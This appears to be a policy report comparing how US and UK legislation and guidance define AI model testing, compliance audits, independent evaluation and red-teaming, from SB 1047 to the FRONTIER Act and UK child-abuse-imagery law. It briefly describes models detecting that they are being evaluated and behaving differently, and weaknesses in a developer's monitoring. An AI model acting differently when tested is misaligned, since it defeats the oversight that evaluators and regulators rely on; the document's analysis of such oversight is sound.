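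Two findings from late 2026 are relevant to whether tests can support a claim of safety. In October METR, an organisation that evaluates models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It considered Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results don't represent its behaviour in ordinary use, and running more tests doesn't fix that.

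SB 1047's first draft relied on the argument that METR found most persuasive, that a model is safe because its abilities are limited. This argument will weaken as models become more capable, and evidence about what a model tends to do is not yet good enough to replace it.

### Who objected to the wording?

Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "without testing it is impossible to rule out" hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models. That is true, but a reader could easily conclude that testing can rule them out.

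His opponents did not press this point. The main technical objection came from a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The coalition described a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer could not test a model before training it, but could not train it before making a positive safety determination.

The coalition had misread the bill. The Senate staff replied that a developer only had to decide *whether* it could make the determination. If it couldn't, which the staff expected to be the usual result, the developer could train the model under safeguards and test it later.

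Two months later the Assembly staff accepted the objection anyway. They quoted an updated version of it and wrote that the bill put developers "in an impossible position". By then the exemption was optional, and the bill provided for testing a model after training to decide whether it qualified. The staff mentioned neither fact in their explanation. Their sounder reason for removing the exemption was that a bill based on the idea that very large models are inherently risky should not excuse some of them from all its duties.

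A dated paper misstates what the bill required and recommends the change that followed, which altered what companies had to do. The mistake was not about how testing works, and it may not have been decisive, because the staff had another reason for the change.

Some of the bill's supporters regretted losing the exemption, which had only required a developer to point out that its model was less capable than others already known to be harmless. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, complained that people had deliberately misrepresented it. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety. That is probably right for a general model that lags behind its rivals, but it is less convincing for a specialised one, which could score poorly on general benchmarks and still be very good at biology.

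Much of the remaining opposition was about liability. The Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, called the certification requirements "unaccountably broad and hopelessly unworkable" and the threats "speculative fiction". The Senate staff replied that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

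In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators replaced enforcement before harm with a system to deter companies from causing it. After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) still objected that the attorney general could seek an injunction before any harm occurred and that companies had too little time to report incidents. Those complaints concern when the state may intervene, rather than what a test can prove. In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the bill's added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

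Opponents also objected to the cost, particularly for startups. Wiener answered that the duties applied only to a handful of developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train, and that he had based them on practices those companies already followed. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, wanted independent audits, because large companies "should not be grading their own homework". The legislators largely agreed, and the final bill required an annual audit from 2026.

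Shortly before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that some opponents had also misstated the required level of confidence in a model's safety. The June text explicitly did not require certainty, and the final bill required reasonable care instead of assurance.

Calvin says "care" replaced "assurance" partly because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. He also explains that developers often work out their tests as they go, so naming them all before training might be impossible. These points about testing are accurate, but he adds that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. The same amendments also limited civil penalties mainly to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, which was close to what Anthropic had asked for a few weeks earlier. So the change reflects both a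 better account of testing and a concession on liability, and Calvin's summary does not show which came first.

### Why did Newsom veto the bill?

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it left out smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous. Out of context, the phrase sounds like a warning about relying too much on safety tests, but he did not discuss the testing provisions or the standard of care.

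The governor's point about size is technically sound, because training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Chamber of Commerce coalition had made the same argument in April, though he may not have taken it from them. The point is still an odd reason to veto the bill. If small models are also dangerous, the remedy is to cover more models, and the bill already required a state agency to update the threshold every year from 2027.

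Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. His objection makes sense for a tool that ranks job applicants, but less sense for the risk that a model helps someone make weapons, because the model keeps its capabilities wherever a customer deploys it. A chatbot installed to suggest recipes can still answer questions about pathogens. The EU's 2021 proposal had the same problem because it sorted systems by their intended purpose.

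Finally, he wanted regulation based on "empirical evidence and science". SB 1047 would have produced some evidence by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. But he seems to have meant that lawmakers should have the evidence before imposing duties on developers.

Lobbying is another possible explanation for the veto. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill as a threat to innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Newsom asked a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to advise on future rules. Fortune (2024) described her as "a vocal opponent" of SB 1047 whose own AI startup had raised $230 million. This does not prove that the companies persuaded him, but nothing in his veto message suggests that he rejected the bill because it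 misunderstood testing.

### Publishing a framework instead

In 2025, Li's group produced the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Wiener based SB 53 on this approach. Ziosi and her co-authors explain that the state trusts developers to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies can then check the developers' claims.

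If governments regulate AI on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless, but if they wait for better evidence, they may act too late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained this dilemma to legislators in 2025 by quoting an earlier *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio. A disclosure law is meant to address it by producing the missing evidence before legislators decide which tests are good enough.

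The developer whose experts made a thousand failed attempts to get help with a weapon would face different questions under the two drafts and SB 53. In February 2024 the state would have asked whether the attempts were enough to exclude the danger. In August it would have asked whether a careful developer would have done more. Under SB 53 the main question is whether the company promised this testing in its published framework and carried it out. If the framework promised only a hundred attempts, a hundred may be enough. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the clause that banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

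SB 53 does not treat any test result as proof that a model is safe, so it avoids reading too much into tests. The drawback is that each developer largely sets the standard for its own tests.

A better understanding of testing explains only part of this change. It explains well why legislators moved from requiring developers to exclude a danger to requiring them to take reasonable care, a shift completed before the veto. It doesn't explain why legislators then dropped the duty of care, since a developer can take reasonable precautions without proving a model safe. Courts apply the same standard to doctors and engineers, who can't guarantee results either.

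The decision to drop audits looks more clearly political. There is more reason to have an outsider check safety tests when they are hard to interpret and companies can choose their own. Yet amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that this change was made "to address opposition concerns", as was raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

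The law took effect in January 2026 and has since inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. There is little evidence yet that it has changed how developers test. In November, Ziosi and her co-authors still treated basic matters as choices for California to make, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They broadly favour the law, and some of the report's writers and advisers have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

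METR's review of Anthropic suggests why disclosure may need more verification than SB 53 provides. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Someone who read only the published documents could not have discovered this.

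## What do the newer US audit and testing bills mean by an evaluation?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but it doesn't require an outsider to check that they do. Legislators in Illinois, Massachusetts and Congress have since tried to add outside checks. Their bills use the terms auditor, evaluator and verifier, but these terms don't reliably indicate what the outsider does. An outsider might test the model, review the developer's own tests, or check whether the developer followed its framework.

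Suppose a developer promises in its framework to try a hundred times to get help with a biological weapon from each new model. It makes the attempts, gets no help, and releases the model. An outsider who checks whether the developer kept its promise will find nothing wrong. One who reviews the tests may object that a hundred trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3 per cent. One who attacks the model may quickly find a prompt that works. Each could call the work a safety audit, and a reporter who saw only the compliance check could write that the model had passed.

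| Text | Status | Must an outsider test the model? | Review the developer's tests? | Check that it followed its framework? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 | Signed in December 2025, then replaced | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026, with audits from 2028 | No | Only to check compliance | Yes, every year |
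| Massachusetts Senate amendment | Before a conference committee in September 2026 | In effect, at least every 120 days | Yes | Yes, every year |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | Left to later rules | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes, every year |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October 2026 | Evaluators assess models, by no set standard | They also assess practices | Not reported |

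### How New York lost its audit and its ban

As introduced in March 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to retain outside auditors to verify compliance and report to the attorney general every year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate text of that version would also have required safety protocols specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

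The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that legislators passed in June, contains no audit requirement. It says a developer's protocol must enable the developer "or third party to comply with the requirements of this article", but the article requires nothing of any third party. The phrase is probably left over from an earlier audit requirement.

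New York's legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before they passed it, so the governor's later negotiations can't explain its disappearance. Several accounts get this wrong. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the duties in the bill sent to the governor. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* says New York passed an audit requirement and then stripped it out in negotiations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) contrasts an "original" act that had one with an amended law that dropped it.

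The June text did ban large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable ...", such as a hundred deaths from a biological weapon. "Deploy" covered the developer's own use of a model, except to develop that model or to evaluate it or other models. A company that used a dangerous model to design its successor would therefore probably have broken the ban. The text also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them.

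Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says she reportedly signed the June version after lawmakers agreed to approve her changes in the new year. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so the ban may have been in force for about eight days in March, unless the amendment applied retroactively.

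The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the ban and now defines deploying a model as making it available to somebody else. Developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state a summary of any such assessment, normally every three months. They must also publish how far "third-party evaluators" were involved in assessing a new model, but a company that involved none could apparently comply by saying so. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

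Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. Cooley describes the result as alignment with California's law. Neither explanation depends on a view of what tests can show. The ban applied to any unreasonable risk, whatever the tests had found, so it did not treat a test result as proof of safety, and dropping it did not correct a technical mistake.

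### Illinois audits the company

Illinois was the first state to require an outside check. The engrossed version of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text one chamber passed) requires a yearly "independent audit of compliance" from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, published its reports on new models and met the section's other duties. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" and must report material deviations, but has no express right to run a model. The signed law has the same scope and access, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

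Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, correctly describe the audit required by Illinois's SB 315 as an audit of developers' compliance. Other summaries describe an audit or test of the AI itself. DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models". The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* says the law enables "independent inspections of AI systems". Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* classifies the duty as a "testing requirement". A legislator elsewhere who relied on these summaries would think that Illinois had already arranged for outsiders to test models.

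Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, called the audit premature. According to NYU Stern, they argued that there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. This objection is stronger against model testing than against a compliance audit. If a company promised to run a hundred trials, an auditor can check whether it did so without an agreed science of AI safety. The auditor will have more trouble if the framework promises only "appropriate" trials, because someone must then decide what is appropriate.

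### Massachusetts separates the audit from the evaluation

The Massachusetts Senate distinguished audits from safety testing more clearly than any other body. In July 2026, it added both requirements to section 106 of an economic development bill through an amendment set out in *Senate No. 3224* (2026). Senator Will Brownsberger's summary, *Economic Development Bill*, correctly describes them as separate.

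The audit is annual and closely follows the Illinois wording. The evaluation must take place at least every 120 days, and it examines the developer's models for each category of catastrophic risk. Evaluators get access to the developer's "most capable frontier models" and can ask questions that the developer must reasonably answer. They also review the developer's latest risk report and must state whether they disagree with any of its claims. The text does not expressly require them to run tests, but access to the models would have little point otherwise.

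Under the amendment, evaluators and auditors must not have any "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer. The EU's code of practice used the same phrase a year earlier, so whoever drafted the amendment had probably read the code.

In early September the bill was before a conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project supported the AI provisions. OpenAI objected, suggesting a requirement for annual third-party audits like the one in Illinois and warning against "fragmented oversight" across the country.

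The loose vocabulary could affect a vote here. The Senate's text already has an annual audit, so replacing that text with the Illinois model would remove the evaluation, and with it the outsider's right to examine the models. But to a legislator who thinks of both duties as audits, OpenAI's suggestion sounds like a change from about four checks a year to one. OpenAI's point about fragmentation is still fair, since a developer could face a different timetable in every state.

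### The FRONTIER Act licenses the evaluators

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft had no legal force, but its plans for frontier models led to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July.

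The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an annual compliance audit of "large" developers, which have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Its audit clause repeats much of the Illinois wording. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also retain an independent verification organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office treats the audit and the verification as separate jobs, and adds that the act is meant to displace closely related state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

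The verifier makes an "assessment" of whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation are adequate. This goes further than a compliance audit, because a developer that followed a bad framework perfectly could still fail. Applicants for a licence must propose the benchmarks and methods they would use, so an assessment may well include testing the model. The Under Secretary for AI Security, a new Commerce official, would set the minimum requirements.

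The measure of adequacy is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage has an expected loss of $100 million. If the developer expects the model to bring $5 billion in benefits, it passes easily. A verifier cannot determine whether the $5 billion is realistic by testing the model.

One licensing rule also requires more of verifiers than they can deliver. Before licensing a verification organisation (IVO), the Under Secretary must find its plan "adequate to ensure that frontier models assessed by the IVO achieve acceptable levels" of mitigation. But a verifier may miss a danger, and it can't force the developer to remove one that it finds. An accurate rule would require a plan that is likely to detect inadequate mitigation. A competent applicant could meet that rule and fail the current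 one, read literally, so the wording could decide who gets a licence. The Under Secretary would probably read it leniently, since nobody could qualify otherwise. The sponsors partly addressed this in a later provision, which lets a verifier keep its licence if it reported the inadequate mitigation and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored.

Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, developed and promotes this approach to independent verification. Staff in California had noticed confusion in SB 813 between certifying a company's conduct and certifying its model. Some of that confusion remains in this bill. The verifier assesses the company's framework and practices, but it can lose its licence over "models verified by the IVO", even though the bill has no procedure for verifying a model.

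### One model under three bills

Suppose a very large developer sells one version of a model and uses a more capable version internally to write code and run experiments. An outside firm runs every test listed in the developer's framework on the version for sale, and the model passes them all. The developer refuses to let the firm examine the internal version.

Under the Illinois General Assembly text, the result depends on what the developer promised in its framework. If it promised outside tests of internal models, the refusal is a material deviation, and the auditor must describe it, explain it and recommend any improvements it has. If the developer promised outside tests only before release, the auditor can report substantial compliance, provided the developer did what it said it would about internal risks. Either way, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within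 30 days and send the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must also send the emergency management agency summaries of its own assessments of internal use, but the text doesn't require anyone in the state government to arrange a test of the internal version.

In Massachusetts, the developer would have broken the law, because the evaluator is entitled to the most capable models, and the attorney general could sue. The evaluator must also publish a report describing its methods and the information it reviewed, which should reveal that it did not see those models. An internal version that is no more capable than the public one but has fewer safeguards is a harder case. The right to see the "most capable" models might not cover it, and the developer's risk report could leave it out. The evaluator would have to argue that access was "reasonably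 necessary" for its work.

The U.S. House bill sets out more steps. The verifier is entitled to access "systems" as well as records, and must consider risks from internal use. The verifier must describe any access it lacked in its report, which goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If the verifier recommends that the developer provide access to the internal version, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. The developer must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment.

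The verifier may also refer the refusal to the US Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million for each day it continues. The Under Secretary may order another assessment. If the verifier determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's use. Lack of access alone would not justify that determination. The compliance auditor might still report that the developer had followed its framework, and the verifier and the auditor could both be right.

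### Who would do the work?

In October, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that lawmakers were "still learning about the job". Its summary described "mandatory AI audits, conducted by AI evaluators", which again mixes the jobs of auditor and evaluator.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes himself as cautious about new rules but wants independent evaluators to see internal models and safety procedures. He notes that Anthropic already gives researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its employees'. METR's October review of Anthropic is a good argument for such access, because material withheld from the public changed METR's view of the company's monitoring.

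Lorica is more worried about who pays the evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. The bills address this to different degrees. The Illinois bill forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result, but an auditor could apparently still earn most of its income from one developer. The Massachusetts bill forbids financial dependence and requires evaluators to disclose their funding sources. It also asks the attorney general to arrange public or pooled funding, subject to the state's budget. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier loses its licence if it is no longer independent of the industry.

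Commentators agree less about standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, wants a federal regime "that can evolve in time" if Congress overrides state laws. These positions are partly compatible, since a regulator can revise a testing standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

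Qualified people are scarce too. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough of them. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also seem to have expected a shortage. The duty to retain a verifier would start no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licenses one with capacity for the work. Verifiers may subcontract to specialists, and Congress's auditors would report the number of verifiers each year. Massachusetts would let several evaluators divide the work and help new organisations start.

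The U.S. House bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection could attract firms that would otherwise avoid the work as too risky, but it also removes a reason to be careful. The main penalty for a sloppy assessment would be the possible loss of a licence.

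### Defining recursive self-improvement

Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces further improvements to AI. Lorica doubts that a ban would mean much without a clear definition. He asks whether the ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results.

A hypothetical clause might forbid a developer "to use a model to improve itself". Read narrowly, it would cover only a model that retrains itself with nobody involved, so a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each change. A broad reading would make a large part of a laboratory's ordinary work illegal, such as a programmer accepting an AI's correction to the training code.

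The Massachusetts Senate avoids the problem by requiring evaluators to assess how well a developer's models can automate AI research, and whether this increases the potential for catastrophe or makes risks harder to monitor. Evaluators can report this as a matter of degree, whereas a ban has to set a threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's internal use for particular purposes, which could include research, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

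Lorica finds it more practical, at least in principle, to make laboratories evaluate internal models before using them to build successors. He asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because members of the public lack a laboratory's research tools and training systems and so may not discover the risks of connecting a model to them.

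### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

On 16 October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under both bills, outside evaluators would assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

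The critics also objected to how the government would stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing an order. The draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

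The reasonable case for involving a judge is that an official who can halt a model can also use that power to punish a company, and Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". The FRONTIER Act has safeguards against this before and after an order takes effect. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent to wait. Provisional orders expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, and the developer can get an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. A mistaken order would still harm the company until somebody overturned it, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave the public at risk while the court deliberated.

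Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on companies' security and with ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Self-certification is harder to defend. The Massachusetts bill also has evaluators certify their own independence, but it sets requirements for that independence and makes them tell the attorney general who pays them. Anthropic supported that bill only weeks earlier and works closely with METR, so it probably understood what independent evaluation involves. The weak rule looks like a deliberate choice to keep the government from controlling who evaluates the company.

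### Misunderstanding, haste or delegation?

Most of the remaining vagueness in these bills comes from delegating details to officials. The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify what an assessment must contain, but it names the official who must specify this within 180 days. The obligation to retain a verifier comes later. This breadth is deliberate and sensible while testing methods are changing so quickly.

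Illinois delegated less carefully. Its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, and the audit provision doesn't assign any agency to define those standards for AI safety. The legislators seem to be relying on a profession that barely exists to write them by 2028. The gap is tolerable mainly because compliance auditors have an easier question to answer than people evaluating a model do.

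Most of the plain errors come from haste. The U.S. House of Representatives bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but other provisions refer to them by letter. Somebody evidently changed the letters to numbers and forgot to update the cross-references. The mistake is harmless because the letters still match the order of the definitions. For example, "subsection (l)" is the twelfth definition, "frontier model".

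Two other slips are more awkward. The bill defines an "assessment" as a licensed verifier's review, but also uses the word for the developer's own risk assessments. Under a literal reading, a developer with no verifier would have no assessments to publish, though a court would almost certainly reject that reading. The developer must also summarise its verifier's finding on whether the developer followed its own framework, but the bill doesn't list that finding among the required contents of the verifier's report. The drafters seem to have mixed up the audit and the assessment here, after separating them earlier.

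Under the Massachusetts Senate text, evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general has a year from the act's effective date to produce the plan that includes standards for evaluators. The first evaluators might therefore have to work without standards.

Misunderstandings are easiest to find in law firms' and journalists' summaries of the bills. The best example in the bills themselves is the licensing rule under which a verifier's plan is supposed to ensure that models are safe. Otherwise, the drafters knew the difference between examining a company and examining its model. Whether the FRONTIER Act would require outsiders to test models depends on rules the Under Secretary has yet to write.

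## What happened to these terms in UK policy?

British officials have written a lot about red-teaming and evaluations, mostly in documents that no company has to follow. The UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons, 18 November 2026). A loose definition in British guidance can therefore mislead people, but it seldom creates or removes a duty.

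The most harmful wording problem was in criminal law, where Parliament had made no clear exception for safety tests. Anyone who tested whether a model would produce child abuse imagery risked committing an offence if it did.

### Guidance from Whitehall

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, and proposed no new duties for companies at first. Ministers hoped that "assurance", which British officials use to mean checks such as audits, impact assessments and performance tests, would help people trust AI. The white paper required none of these checks, but a law that required only "assurance" would let a company pick the easiest one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party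 AI assurance roadmap* (2025) later treated assurance as a market for the government to support.

The same department published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* in October 2023, days before the summit at Bletchley Park. It described nine practices that AI companies might adopt, one of which was "model evaluations and red teaming". Pairing the terms did no harm in a voluntary guide, because companies did not have to do either. If a statute used the same heading without defining the terms, a company could argue that a single exercise met both requirements.

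The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023 to test advanced models, was more precise. Its account of its evaluations from February 2024 listed four methods:

- automated sets of questions about dangerous subjects
- red-teaming, in which experts probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards
- studies of how much a model helps people to carry out a harmful task
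- tests of models that act on their own

Red-teaming was now one kind of evaluation, as it is in the EU's AI Act. The institute also said it did not aim to declare any system safe and took no responsibility for decisions to release one. Few official texts in Europe or North America guard so directly against treating a test result as proof of safety.

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the institute offers to work with companies on technical practices but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hopes the results could later inform formal technical standards. Today's loose wording could acquire legal force this way, because legislators often refer to standards instead of writing their own definitions. Colorado did so in 2024 when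 it relied on NIST's meaning of red-teaming.

The institute can't require companies to show it their models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it depends on their goodwill, but also credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Even a perfect definition of "evaluation" would not help the institute if a developer declined to hand over the model.

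### The Lords ask for compulsory tests

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models in its report *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024. It also asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of how AI might lead to a catastrophe and what the warning signs would be. That assessment would have helped with the tests, which are hard to design until somebody has decided what they should detect.

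Four days later, ministers responded to the consultation on their white paper. They accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, but thought that binding rules introduced too soon could quickly go out of date. This judgement about timing did not depend on any mistake about what tests can show. If anything, it reflected the same uncertainty about testing methods that Dario Amodei had described to American senators the previous summer.

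Labour won the general election that July and promised in the King's Speech to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, Parliament had still not passed such a law.

### Ofcom's definition of red-teaming

Ofcom, which regulates online safety, published a discussion paper on red-teaming for generative AI in July 2024. The paper described red-teaming as a type of evaluation in which a team attacks a model to see whether it will produce harmful content. Ofcom said the team then tries to fix the weaknesses, for example by adding filters.

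The last step in Ofcom's definition conflates testing with repair. A company that tested its model, found forty working attacks and released it unchanged could say that it had red-teamed the model in most senses of the term, but Ofcom's definition would also require it to fix the weaknesses it found. If a statute required red-teaming and adopted this definition, the mistake would, unusually, make the duty stricter.

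No statute adopts the discussion paper's definition of red-teaming. The paper is not formal guidance, and the Online Safety Act 2023 never mentions red-teaming. The Act requires the services it covers, such as social networks and search engines, to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. A platform with its own image generator might well use a red team to assess that risk, and Ofcom might be unimpressed if it had done no such testing. But the platform would have to defend its risk assessment, and meeting the paper's definition would make no difference.

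Ofcom's later rules are also about content. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that measures finalised on 16 November will require large platforms to use tools that detect child sexual abuse material, including previously unseen images, in what users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. A platform can comply by detecting an illegal image after somebody uploads it, whereas a red team tests beforehand whether a model can make one.

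### How a safety test could be a crime

A developer that followed Ofcom's advice for this kind of image would have risked breaking the Protection of Children Act 1978. Under the Act, it is an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, or an indecent "pseudo-photograph", meaning an image that appears to be a photograph. An AI-generated image is most likely a pseudo-photograph, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet on the law meant to solve the problem.

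A tester who deliberately asks a model for such an image, and gets one, has arguably made it. Testers therefore risked breaking the law only when a test succeeded, which was when they found the fault their employer most needed to know about. The offence also covers distributing such images, so a tester could have added to their legal risk by sending them to the engineers who had to fix the model.

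The 1978 Act does excuse somebody who needed to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. But the accused has to prove that need, and a company's lawyers could not know in advance whether a court would accept that a routine test before release was necessary for this purpose. That uncertainty explains the careful wording of the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which the Home Office sent to Parliament on 12 November 2025. It says companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for this material. Companies therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a repair had worked.

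The Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that finds and removes such images online, also noted in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could commit an offence if a product inadvertently created criminal imagery. A fortnight later the government's spokesman told the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

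Parliament wrote the offence decades before anyone could prompt a computer for a realistic picture, so the lack of an exception for red-teaming did not come from misunderstanding the technique. Parliament also had sound reasons to allow few exceptions, since offenders would claim to be researchers. Yet the missing exception affected safety work more directly than most of the faulty definitions in American and European drafts. Developers could still filter their training data, block suspicious requests and draw inferences from how a model handled lawful ones, but they could not safely run the one test that would show whether those measures worked.

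### From offenders' models to everybody's

The Crime and Policing Bill already dealt with part of the problem before the November amendment by making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA (child sexual abuse) image-generator". Offenders produce these by further training an ordinary image model on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Clause 63 let ministers authorise tests to investigate such generators.

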